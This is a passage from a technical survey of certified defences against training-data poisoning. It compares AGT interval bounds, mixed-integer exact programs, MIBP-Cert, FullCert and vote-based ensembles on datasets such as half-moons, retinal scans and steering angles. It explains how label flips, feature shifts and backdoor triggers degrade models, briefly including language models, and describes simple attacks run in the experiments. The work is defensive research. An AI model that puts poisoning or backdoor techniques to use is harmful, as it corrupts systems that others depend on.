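so a point with $s_i=0$ keeps its original features and a point with $s_i=1$ can move by up to $\epsilon$. Under removal, $s_i=1$ deletes the point's gradient $\delta^{(t,i)}$ from every update. If the batch $\mathcal B$ has $b$ points, the update at step $t$ becomes

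$$\Big(b-\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}s_i\Big)\big(\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(t-1)}\big)=-\alpha\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}(1-s_i)\,\delta^{(t,i)}.$$

For substitution, the program adds n points with unknown features and labels, and binary variables to swap them in. The added points must come from a bounded set, such as all images with valid pixel values. Their gradients are then bounded too, so the program can cover substitution without clipping.

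Each layer of the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations. These products make the constraints quadratic, and the full name of the program is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Each ReLU needs a binary variable $a$, which equals 1 if the neuron is active. If the neuron's input $\hat z$ must lie between a negative limit $L$ and a positive limit $U$, the constraints

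$$\hat z\le z\le\hat z-L(1-a),\qquad 0\le z\le U a$$

force the output $z$ to equal $\hat z$ when $a=1$ and zero when $a=0$. Interval bound propagation can supply $L$ and $U$. (The AGT paper prints this encoding with a sign error that would rule out active neurons. The form above follows the group's February 2026 paper.) The backward pass can reuse $a$, because it also equals the derivative of the ReLU.

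The squared-error loss is easy to encode because its derivative is linear. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\hat y)$ for labels of −1 and 1, is a ReLU, so it needs one more binary variable per example and step. Cross-entropy involves exponentials and has no exact encoding of this kind, so the exact results for classifiers all use the hinge loss.

Every training step gets its own copy of the parameters, and the update formula links each copy to the one before. The solver finds the parameter region by running twice for each parameter, first to minimise its final value and then to maximise it.

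This removes nearly all the causes of looseness in interval AGT. Since each $s_i$ has one value for the whole run, a point missing in one pass is missing in every pass and for every parameter. The budget applies once to the whole dataset instead of once per batch. Each gradient also depends on the same parameter values that the step then updates. The remaining cause is the box shape of the region, which comes from bounding each parameter separately.

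### Relaxations and shorter windows

The exact program quickly becomes too large. For a network with $L$ layers of $W$ neurons, trained for $T$ steps on batches of $B$ points out of $N$, the number of binary variables grows in proportion to $WLBT+N$. Sosnin and colleagues therefore also test relaxations, which loosen some of the constraints. A relaxed program allows every real training run and some impossible ones, so its bounds are sound but may be too wide.

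One relaxation lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. An attacker with a budget of one can then half-flip two labels, or flip a hundredth of each of 100 labels. Neurons can also be half active. If a neuron's input is limited to between −1 and 1 and its actual value is 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any output up to 0.5. With looser limits of −10 and 10, they allow up to 5. The limits on intermediate quantities therefore strongly affect the result of the relaxed program, whereas in the exact program they only affect the solving time.

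The products can also be relaxed, with a method that Garth McCormick published in 1976. For $c=ab$, with $a$ between $a_L$ and $a_U$ and $b$ between $b_L$ and $b_U$, his envelopes replace the product by four linear constraints:

$$c\ge a_Lb+ab_L-a_Lb_L,\qquad c\ge a_Ub+ab_U-a_Ub_U,$$
$$c\le a_Lb+ab_U-a_Lb_U,\qquad c\le a_Ub+ab_L-a_Ub_L.$$

If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 2, then at $a=b=1$ the constraints allow $c$ to be anything from 0 to 2 instead of the exact product, 1. The constraints give the exact product at the corners of the box.

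Relaxing both the binary variables and the products leaves a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. The program gets larger, though, because each product of a weight and an activation needs its own variable for every example in every batch.

Splitting the training run also saves time. The rolling-horizon method solves a window of a few steps exactly, records a box around the resulting parameters, and starts the next window from that box. This preserves dependences within each window, but passing on only the box loses those between windows.

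In the toy problem with one removable point, solving an exact program for each single step gives a range of [0.747, 1.307] after the second step. This matches full retraining, while intervals give [0.560, 1.587]. After the third step, the single-step programs give [0.915, 1.517], but the true range is [0.915, 1.456]. Reaching 1.517 would require (1, 1) to be missing in the first two steps and (2, 2) in the third, which is impossible for a single dataset. With further training, the bounds converge to the same values as the true range.

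### The half-moons test

Sosnin and colleagues compared all these methods on half-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, on 128 points. Its inputs were the two coordinates and their products up to third order, for nine features and, with the offset, ten parameters. Training took seven passes over the data in batches of 64, or 14 steps. The attacker could flip one label, so retraining with each label flipped in turn gave the exact answer.

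The table shows the total width of the region, summed over the ten parameters, with the computing time in seconds in brackets.

| Steps per window | Intervals | Linear program | Binaries relaxed | Products relaxed | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2.2) | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | – | 275.4 (59.7) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
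| 5 | – | 243.7 (85.5) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | – | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (whole run) | – | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Solving the exact program for the whole run took 54 minutes and gave a box with a total width of 15.3. For every parameter, some label flip produced the lower limit and some flip produced the upper one, so no valid box can have a smaller total width. The interval region was 22 times as wide as necessary. Computing it took 2.2 seconds, about 1/1,500 of the time.

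Most of the looseness in the relaxed programs came from the binary variables. Over the whole run, relaxing only the products widened the region from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing only the binaries widened it to 201.9. Relaxing only the binaries also took more than nine hours, since products of unknowns are hard for a solver even without binary variables. Relaxing both gives a linear program, which reached almost the same width, 207.7, in 157 seconds.

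Splitting the run into windows also loosened the bounds. Solving an exact program for each step separately gave a total width of 198.5, 13 times the true value. This approach lets the attacker flip a different label at each of the 14 steps. After each step, it also discards information about which parameter values can occur together.

Longer windows did not always help, since exact windows of seven steps gave a wider region than windows of five. With three steps, the exact program gave 79.0 and its relaxation gave 78.2, which should be impossible if the solver finishes both. The likely reason is the one-hour time limit on each minimisation or maximisation. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but a looser one. The exact program for the whole run took less than an hour in total, so none of its 20 parts can have reached the time limit.

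Even with exact limits on every parameter, the area where Sosnin and colleagues could certify predictions was slightly smaller than the area where no label flip changed the prediction. The gap comes from the corners of the box, which combine limits that no single flip produces together, as in the earlier toy model with an offset $c$.

A region with slanted sides can close such gaps. The solver can maximise any weighted sum of the parameters, and each maximum adds one flat side to the region. In that toy model, the output at $x=-1$ is $c-\theta$. Its maximum is −0.133, which certifies that the output is negative, as the box could not.

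The factor of 22 for this dataset should not be assumed to hold for others. Sosnin and colleagues call intervals extremely loose with so little data, since one altered label out of 64 is a large share of a batch. The model also has no hidden neurons, so the test does not measure the looseness that comes from depth.

They also compared the perturbation models on a larger half-moons dataset. They trained a logistic regression on the same cubic features, with all 3,000 points in one batch, and computed interval regions for several budgets. Removal gave the tightest bounds, because it involves only the gradients of points already in the data. Feature and label changes gave looser bounds, and substitution gave the loosest. They did not compare these regions with exact answers, so part of the ranking could reflect how loose each bounding rule is.

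### MIBP-Cert: one exact step at a time

A second group, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), developed a similar approach in *MIBP-Cert*, which treats each training step exactly and puts a box around the parameters after every step. They first posted the method as *BiCert* in December 2024 and presented it under its new name at NeurIPS in 2025.

For a model with $m$ parameters, each step requires $2m$ programs, one minimisation and one maximisation per parameter. All share the same constraints, which cover the altered data, the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the update. In a small example from the paper, two inputs lie between 0 and 2, one neuron computes their sum, and another computes their difference. The output is the second neuron's ReLU minus the first's. Intervals give an output range of −4 to 2 because they treat the two neurons as unrelated. The program gives the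 exact range, −4 to 0, since the difference of two non-negative numbers cannot exceed their sum.

Lorenz and colleagues also argue that their bounds stay stable during training. Unlike an interval update, an exact step can narrow a parameter's range, as it does in the toy problem. Their convergence argument assumes a convex loss, but the losses of neural networks with hidden layers are not convex. For those networks, their evidence for stability is that they saw no divergence in their experiments.

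In the main experiments, every feature of every training point could change by up to $\epsilon$. For Two-Moons, another version of the half-moons data, the network had 20 hidden neurons and 102 parameters and was trained on 100 points. The experiment compared the method's certified accuracy with that of AGT and of FullCert, an earlier interval method by the same authors.

| Largest change ε | AGT | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
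|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

For small changes, the methods perform almost equally, and those that need less computation are slightly ahead. For changes of 0.01, MIBP-Cert is about ten percentage points better. Lorenz and colleagues ran AGT themselves for this comparison, using its mixture of intervals and CROWN and a budget equal to the whole dataset.

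The paper also claims that MIBP-Cert varies less between random seeds than FullCert, but the reported standard deviations only partly support this. They are listed as 0.05 to 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 3.6 to 11.2 for FullCert. With 200 test points, accuracy can change only in steps of half a percentage point. Runs that average 83.3% must therefore include some that differ by at least half a point, which rules out a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The MIBP-Cert figures are probably fractions, which would make them 5 to 6 points. In that case, MIBP-Cert varied less than FullCert only at the largest $\epsilon$.

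On three standard tasks, MIBP-Cert matched or beat FullCert at every setting. With two species of iris, MIBP-Cert certified all the test flowers at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 40% at $\epsilon=0.3$, while FullCert certified 88% and 20%. With all three species, the lead was only four percentage points at both non-zero settings, which is one flower in the test set of 25. The gain was clearest on breast cancer diagnosis, with 369 training cases and 100 test cases, where MIBP-Cert certified 94% at $\epsilon=0.001$ and 51% at $\epsilon=0.01$, compared with 83% and 38% for FullCert.

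The method can also handle changes that don't fit a simple distance limit. A user can require that values only rise, that certain classes stay untouched, or that a categorical answer changes to another valid answer. Lorenz and colleagues tried this on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, using a model that predicted how often people see a doctor. When they let every missing answer about mental health take any valid value, 98.6% of the test predictions stayed the same. When they did this for missing answers to all the questions, 95.8% did. When they allowed for people having rated their mental health one level too high, 91.5% stayed the same. The model was only 56.3% accurate on three classes, so many of the stable predictions were wrong.

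Computing time limits the method to small models. On Two-Moons at the smallest $\epsilon$, one pass through the data took 19 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for AGT. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the first pass took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. Larger batches are a particular problem for the method, although interval AGT benefits from them. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the solver examined 36 branches in the first two steps with batches of 10, and 174,552 with batches of 100.

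### How the two groups compare their methods

Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are closely related to those of Lorenz and colleagues, but describe that work as a subset of AGT because it considers only bounded changes to all the training points and only one training step per program. This is a fair description of the main experiments. AGT also covers changes to a limited number of points, as well as the removal and substitution of points, and its programs can span the whole training run. In the half-moons test, this longer span reduced the total width from 198.5 to 15.3.

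The word "subset" is still too strong. Sosnin and colleagues were commenting on the 2024 version, and the published paper allows logical and conditional constraints on the data that AGT's three perturbation models do not include. The AGT paper also has no experiment comparable to the survey experiment.

The comparison by Lorenz and colleagues is also partly out of date, because it covers the 2024 interval method and not AGT's later programs. They say that method handles a limit on the number of changed points only when the whole dataset forms a single batch. This understates what the method covers, since AGT's budget per batch also holds as a budget for the whole dataset.

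Neither group has tested the other's exact method on a shared problem. The single-step exact program in the half-moons test resembles MIBP-Cert, but Sosnin and colleagues built it themselves. They used it for a label flip, whereas the main MIBP-Cert experiments change features. The program's width of 198.5 is therefore weak evidence of how MIBP-Cert performs on the task it was designed for.

### Training and testing in one program

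A February 2026 paper by Sosnin, Jodie Knapp and three colleagues, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removes the intermediate parameter box. It adds the test evaluation to the program that describes the training run. The final parameters feed into a forward pass for every test point, and one more binary variable per point records the predicted class. The solver then searches for the poisoned dataset that causes the most test errors. For a given seed and threat, the method is sound and complete if the solver finishes.

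The solver searches for solutions that satisfy all the constraints, each of which is a real attack with a specific poisoned dataset and a known number of errors. At the same time, it splits the program into cases and relaxes each one to find the dual bound, a number of errors that no attack can exceed. This bound is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early. If the number of errors from the best known attack equals the dual bound, that number is the exact worst case. If instead the best known attack causes 6 errors on 40 test points and the dual bound is 9, the worst case is between 6 and 9 errors, and the certified accuracy is at least 31 out of 40.

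Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues speed up the search for attacks by taking the best one so far, exchanging a few poisoned labels for clean ones, and retraining many candidates at once on a graphics processor. They speed up the lowering of the dual bound by tightening the limits on the model's test outputs. Doing this separately for each test point would require solving two hard problems per point, so they solve two problems for a single imaginary point that can lie anywhere in a region around all the test points. For substitution, they keep the original points and the substitutes in separate variables, so that the loose limits needed for arbitrary data apply only to the substitutes.

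All the experiments used linear models, with a time limit of one hour. On two species from the Iris dataset, an attacker could replace eight of the 80 training flowers with arbitrary data. The tighter limits made the dual bound fall faster but hardly helped to find attacks. The local search found strong attacks early, and combining the two substantially shortened the time needed to prove optimality.

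The task in the Diabetes dataset is to predict disease progression from ten features. The attacker could shift 50 of the 320 training labels by up to 0.5 to keep the training loss as high as possible throughout the run. The solver found the best attack, which made the loss swing up and down instead of settling. A budget of 50 was feasible here, probably because linear regression with squared error needs binary variables only to choose which points to alter.

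Label flips on half-moons were much harder. With 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver proved an attack optimal only for budgets of five flips or fewer. With six or more, it ran out of time and returned a certificate that was valid but perhaps not exact. The small size of the problem helped even where the solver succeeded. Up to four flips give only about four million possible datasets, and the paper notes that the local search can prove optimality at such budgets by trying them all. Allowing a fifth flip adds about 75 million datasets.

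In all these settings, the earlier incomplete methods, including AGT and MIBP-Cert, certified an accuracy of 0%, according to the paper, which gives no separate figures for them. The paper attributes this to the small datasets. Size cannot be the only reason, since MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% on Two-Moons with the same number of training points. There, however, the attacker could only change the features slightly, and a flipped label or an arbitrary new point does much more damage to a small batch. The new method's certificates can never be weaker than the interval ones, because it starts from interval limits and only tightens them.

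### Exactness at a larger scale

Complexity theory suggests that exact methods will remain slow. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the smallest number of label flips that can change a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. In their setting, the attacker does not know how the victim trains the model, and an attack succeeds if any linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the wanted prediction. This differs from asking what one fixed training run would produce, so the theorem does not apply directly to the programs above, but it shows that poisoning problems can be hard even when the model is simple.

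Another line of work gets exact answers by changing the model. As a neural network becomes infinitely wide, its training behaves more and more like a classical method with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and colleagues used this in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* to turn label flipping into a mixed-integer linear program. Their work predates the February 2026 paper, so that paper's claim to be the first exact method holds only for networks of finite width.

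Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the kernel program is practical only for a few hundred labelled points. They found a version that runs in polynomial time and works on standard image datasets. Its speed is easiest to understand for two classes and a squared-error loss. In that case, an infinitely wide network's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on the labels. The worst n flips are therefore the n that push the sum furthest towards the other class, and sorting finds them.

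Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not use AGT's regions in their main experiments because the bounds become useless after a few training steps, especially with many classes. They do use AGT in an additional experiment on finite-width networks, where their own certificate is no longer exact. The kernel only approximates how these networks train, so a proof about the infinite-width version does not guarantee what a finite network will predict.

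## Poisoning certificates on larger datasets

Researchers have computed exact certificates for ordinary finite-width networks only on problems with at most a few hundred training points. On larger datasets, they have used interval bounds, sometimes with the modified CROWN forward pass. The strength of the resulting guarantees depends on the attacker's goal.

### What the attacker wants

Sosnin and colleagues consider untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. For each, they bound a different quantity $J(\theta)$ over the parameter region $\Theta$.

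An untargeted attack tries to make the model useless. Its objective is the average loss on $k$ chosen examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal L\big(f(x^{(i)},\theta),\,y^{(i)}\big).$$

With squared error, the worst loss on an example occurs at whichever end of the output interval is further from the label.

A targeted attack tries to cause particular mistakes. The model owner specifies a safe set $S(x,y)$ of acceptable predictions for each example, and $J$ is the share of examples with a prediction outside it:

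$$J(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb 1\big[f(x^{(i)},\theta)\notin S(x^{(i)},y^{(i)})\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If only the true label is safe, the certified accuracy is 1 minus an upper bound on $J$. The safe set can also include other labels. For example, a car's owner might accept it mistaking a lane marking for a person, which would make it brake unnecessarily, but not mistaking a person for a lane marking, which could kill someone. To check whether a prediction is safe, AGT finds every class that some model in the region might predict. Suppose the score for "person" lies between 2 and 4, the score for "cyclist" between 1 and 3, and the score for "lane marking" between −1 and 1.5. No model in the region can predict "lane marking", because its highest score is below the lowest score for "person". The prediction is therefore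 certified if both "person" and "cyclist" are safe.

A backdoor attack makes the model fail only when a trigger appears. If $V(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can turn $x$ into, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb 1\big[\text{some }x^*\in V(x^{(i)})\text{ has }f(x^*,\theta)\notin S(x^{(i)},y^{(i)})\big].$$

A certificate for unaltered test inputs would not cover such an attack, because a model could be certified correct on every clean input and still fail on every input with the trigger. The check must therefore treat the test input as an interval too. It covers only triggers inside $V(x)$, which in the experiments allows each pixel to change by at most $\epsilon$. A bright sticker in the corner of an image would usually exceed that limit.

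The region also contains the model trained on clean data, so a backdoor certificate has to prove that this model is robust to small changes to its inputs. Many networks lack this robustness even without poisoning.

For all three objectives, AGT finds the worst case for each test example separately and then averages the results. The resulting bound is sound but can be loose. If an attacker could spoil either of two predictions but never both, the true worst-case accuracy would be 50%, but AGT would certify 0%. Sosnin and colleagues mention that a joint calculation over all the examples would give a tighter bound, but it takes more computation and they did not use it.

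### Household electricity use

The largest dataset in the poisoning experiments has 2,049,280 records of household electricity consumption, with 11 features each. Sosnin and colleagues trained a regression network on it with one hidden layer of 50 neurons and about 650 parameters in total. AGT tracked all the parameters through one pass over the data in batches of 10,000, which takes about 205 steps. After each step, it computed upper and lower bounds on the mean squared error on test data.

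The bounds loosened as the attacker was allowed to alter more points (n) or make larger changes to the features (ε) or labels (ν). They were still non-vacuous at n = 10,000, where every record in every batch could be slightly wrong, so the certificate holds even if someone has altered all two million records, provided the alterations are small. A non-vacuous bound gives some useful information about the error, but it may be well above the error with clean data.

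For changes of equal size, altered labels widened the bounds less than altered features, because a feature's interval passes through both the forward and the backward pass, while the label enters only the backward pass. In classification, altered labels widened the bounds more, because flipping a label is a much bigger change than slightly shifting a feature. For a half-moons classifier with 128 hidden neurons, five flipped labels widened the bounds about as much as 200 altered inputs.

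Sosnin and colleagues also attacked the household model. In one attack, they altered the features of 2,000 records per batch by up to 0.02, choosing each change to push selected parameters in a chosen direction. The poisoned training runs stayed close to the clean one, while the certified boxes were much wider. In another attack, they tried to stop the model from learning one record by replacing some of each batch with copies of that record's features and giving the copies random labels. To test the lower bound on the loss, they inserted copies with the correct label, which made the model learn the record faster. All the results stayed within the certified bounds, but none came close to them.

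These tests don't measure how loose the bounds are, because the attacks were simple and used randomly chosen victims. The true worst case may lie anywhere between the attacks' results and the bounds.

### Retinal scans

The next experiment used OCTMNIST, a collection of small retinal scans with one normal class and three abnormal ones. The task was to classify each scan as normal or abnormal. The model had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 small filters that slide across the image, followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons, each of which receives every output of the previous layer.

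Sosnin and colleagues first trained the whole network without the rarest abnormal class, drusen, which are deposits beneath the retina. They then froze the convolutional layers and fine-tuned the end of the network on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. Only this second stage ran under AGT, and only the drusen scans were under suspicion. (An appendix gives the share of new data as 30%, but the poisoning percentages in the main text fit 50%.)

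The pretrained model is a natural baseline because it was not trained on the suspect scans and so cannot have been harmed by them. If the certified accuracy after fine-tuning is lower than the pretrained model's accuracy, the owner can no longer prove that using the new data was worth the risk.

When the attacker could alter only the images, the certified accuracy fell below this level once the changes to about 500 scans per batch exceeded 0.02. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. When the attacker could alter only the labels, the accuracy fell below this level with about 600 wrong labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans in each batch. For the whole dataset, the guarantee still covers only about 500 scans or 600 labels in total, unless the poisoned examples are spread at random over the batches.

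The result for altered images also depends on how the model was pretrained. Sosnin and colleagues used a robust training method from Wicker and colleagues, so that small changes to an image would have little effect on the frozen layers' output. An ordinary pretrained model would probably give weaker certificates.

When both images and labels could be changed arbitrarily, the guarantees were weaker and depended on clipping. Both AGT papers state that increasing κ raises the certified accuracy and lowers the ordinary accuracy. This seems backwards, because a higher κ clips less and gives each injected example more influence. The intended claim is probably that stronger clipping, meaning a lower κ, has these effects. That reading agrees with Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, who found that smaller clipping values gave tighter bounds.

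In a separate test, Sosnin and colleagues labelled randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy. The model's accuracy fell considerably but stayed above the certified minimum. Mislabelling can therefore do real harm here, and the certified drop in accuracy is not due only to loose bounds.

The backdoor certificates were weak. The attacker could change training and test images by the same ε, and an ε of 0.009, little more than two grey levels, reduced certified accuracy to below 50% even with no poisoned training data. Most of the weakness therefore came from certifying the clean model against altered inputs. Sosnin and colleagues point out that a tighter method for the final check could improve this result without changing the parameter region.

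### Steering angles

The third experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. It has convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters, followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five driving videos from a Udacity dataset. They then fine-tuned the dense layers on another video, which had difficult lighting, for two passes in batches of 10,000. They assumed that some of that video's steering angles might be wrong.

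Fine-tuning improved the predictions on the new video. The certified error rose with the number of suspect labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how wrong each label could be. Sosnin and colleagues show the range of possible steering angles for 300 suspect labels per batch, each off by at most 0.01. The certificate limits the average error and the steering angle on single images, but it does not guarantee that the car would stay on the road, since small steering errors can add up as it drives.

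AGT slowed training by very different amounts on the three tasks. It increased the time per training step from 42 to 53 seconds for the steering model, from 0.12 to 0.25 seconds for the household model, and from 0.10 to 0.96 seconds for the retinal model. The usual estimate that AGT takes less than twice the normal training time does not hold for the retinal model.

### FullCert

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, developed another interval method at about the same time as AGT. It covers training and use together. Every feature of every training example may change by up to $\epsilon$, and every feature of the test input by up to $\epsilon'$. A prediction is certified if

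$$f(x',\theta)=y\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and every }x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon'.$$

This is the backdoor condition with the true label as the only safe prediction. The training labels stay fixed, and any number of examples can be altered.

Lorenz and colleagues trained three-layer networks on Two-Moons and MNIST 1/7, which contains only the handwritten ones and sevens. For Two-Moons, they used 1,000 training points and allowed changes of 0.001 in both training and test data. For MNIST 1/7, they used 9,831 training images and allowed changes of 0.0001. Networks trained from random parameters reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on MNIST 1/7, compared with about 50% accuracy for guessing.

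The digit result is weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level, so an attacker who has to save the images in the usual 256-level format could not make it.

Lorenz and colleagues first trained models on 100 examples that they assumed to be clean, stopping at different levels of accuracy, and then applied certified training. Models that started this second stage closer to their final accuracy ended with higher certified accuracy, but the stage added less to their accuracy. The retinal and steering experiments also start from a pretrained model, so there is less left to learn during certified training.

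The paper also analyses why certified training can fail. In a simple convex problem, each gradient step moves the parameters towards the optimum. The optimum depends on the data, so allowing for altered data turns it into an interval. Once the parameter interval overlaps this interval, it is no longer clear which side of the optimum the parameters are on. The bounds then have to include steps in the wrong direction, and they begin to diverge. This happens near the optimum, which normal training tries to get as close to as possible.

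### What makes the guarantees stronger or weaker

The substitution rule shows how several training settings interact. Every step allows for n injected examples with gradients anywhere between −κ and κ. With a batch size of $b$, this alone widens each parameter's interval by $2\alpha n\kappa/b$. After $T$ steps with a constant learning rate, the width is therefore at least

$$\frac{2\alpha Tn\kappa}{b}.$$

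A single pass over $N$ examples takes $N/b$ steps, so the minimum width becomes $2\alpha Nn\kappa/b^2$. Doubling the batch size cuts the minimum width to a quarter, because each injected example counts half as much and training takes half as many steps. The model also learns less in fewer steps, and if the owner doubles the learning rate to compensate, the minimum width only halves.

Clipping at κ limits how far training can move a parameter to $\alpha T\kappa$. The region's minimum width is $2n/b$ times this distance at any clipping level, or 20% of it with 600 injected examples in a batch of 6,000. Stronger clipping makes the region smaller mainly by keeping the model closer to its starting point. This hurts performance much more when the model still has a lot to learn than when it starts out nearly good enough.

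The experiments are mostly consistent with this. On the household data, with 100 altered records per batch and feature changes of up to 0.01, larger batches gave tighter bounds. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster but also made the bounds worsen faster. Wider networks and deeper networks both had looser bounds.

Larger batches did not improve FullCert's certified accuracy on Two-Moons with ε = 0.01, which was 72.5% for batches of 50 and 100, and 70.5% for batches of 500 and 1,000. They did not help because the attacker can alter every example under FullCert, so there are no clean examples to dilute the altered ones.

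Lorenz and colleagues conclude from their analysis that training should use few steps and keep them small. These aims conflict, since smaller steps usually mean more of them. In their tests, certified accuracy barely changed with the learning rate. It was 71% at a rate of 0.01, 75% at 1 and 72% at 10. They suggest that faster learning helped by leaving fewer steps in which errors could build up.

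Width had no simple effect either. With 10, 20, 30 and 40 neurons per hidden layer, the certified accuracy was 71.5%, 72.5%, 79% and 63%. A larger network can fit the data better, but its bounds also become looser. These differences may be partly noise, because results at the same ε had a standard deviation of 11 points across random seeds. The size of the allowed changes mattered more. At ε = 0.1, the average certified accuracy fell to 36.7%, and some runs did not converge.

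### How much of each network the certificates cover

The datasets in these experiments are much larger than those used with exact methods, but the parts of the networks trained under certification are still small.

| Task | Part trained under certification | Examples | Batch size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | Whole network (50 hidden neurons) | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 |
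| Retinal scans | Dense part only | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles | Dense layers only | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Two-Moons (FullCert) | Whole three-layer network | 1,000 | 100 | up to 100 |
| MNIST 1/7 (FullCert) | Whole three-layer network | 9,831 | 100 | up to 100 |

The certified part of the retinal model may have only 100 to 200 weights. Sosnin and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that they trained only the final dense layer, and the count is that small if they mean the output layer. An appendix to the 2024 paper mentions "final dense layers", which would include the much larger layer of 100 neurons before the output layer.

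In both fine-tuning experiments, the guarantees take the pretrained weights as given, including those in the frozen layers, so they do not cover an attacker who poisoned the pretraining data. This is a serious gap for owners who download a pretrained model, because they usually can't inspect the data it was trained on.

By October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker had used AGT on classifiers built on top of much larger models. They applied it to a small network trained on MNIST and to classifiers on top of ResNet-18, a standard image network, using photos from ImageNet. They also trained classifiers to detect hate speech in tweets, using the internal representations of three language models (Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B) as input. AGT tracked only the classifiers, not the language models. The ImageNet bounds loosened as the classifiers got deeper.

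These certificates concern performance on new data, and the paper does not report certified accuracy under poisoning. An owner could use the same parameter regions to check whether individual predictions are robust to poisoning, but the paper does not show how many would pass.

As of late 2026, no published parameter region appears to cover the full training of a modern image or language model. However, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) directly addresses poisoning of language models, with guarantees for generated text based on how many training examples an attacker would have to modify. Fine-tuning only part of the model made its method much faster but weakened the guarantees. According to its certificates, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is much more secure than direct preference optimisation, which trains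 it on pairs of better and worse answers.

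## Comparison with ensemble, smoothing and sampling certificates

Other certificates against poisoning tolerate far more altered examples than parameter regions do. Most require the owner to replace the training procedure with one that is easier to analyse, such as training thousands of small models that vote or training with random noise.

### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes from these models. Each example belongs to only one part, so adding or deleting an example can change at most one vote.

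Suppose that eight of eleven models classify an image as a seven and three classify it as a one. Two changes to the data can turn the result into six against five at worst, so the answer stays the same. A third change could reverse it. In general, if $v_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the answer is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(v_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

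additions and deletions. The indicator accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

The part an example goes into must depend only on that example, since otherwise one deletion could move other examples to different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. They also sort each part before training and fix the random seeds, so that the examples in a part determine its model. The certificate therefore covers real retraining after a deletion, whereas AGT must leave a gap in the batch where the deleted example was.

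If an attacker can change only labels, every model can safely use all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant, SS-DPA, learns image features from the whole unlabelled dataset and then trains each model on the labels in its own part. A label flip counts as one change here. The table shows results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still certified correct.

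| Dataset and threat | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST, label flips | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
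| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

An ensemble of $k$ models cannot tolerate more than $k/2$ changes, so large certificates need many models. This leaves each model with little training data. With 3,000 models, each part of MNIST contains only about 20 images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models made both the accuracy and the certificate worse.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the votes can also protect against backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool the ensemble trained on clean data. AGT's backdoor certificates must also prove this condition.

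### Random labels

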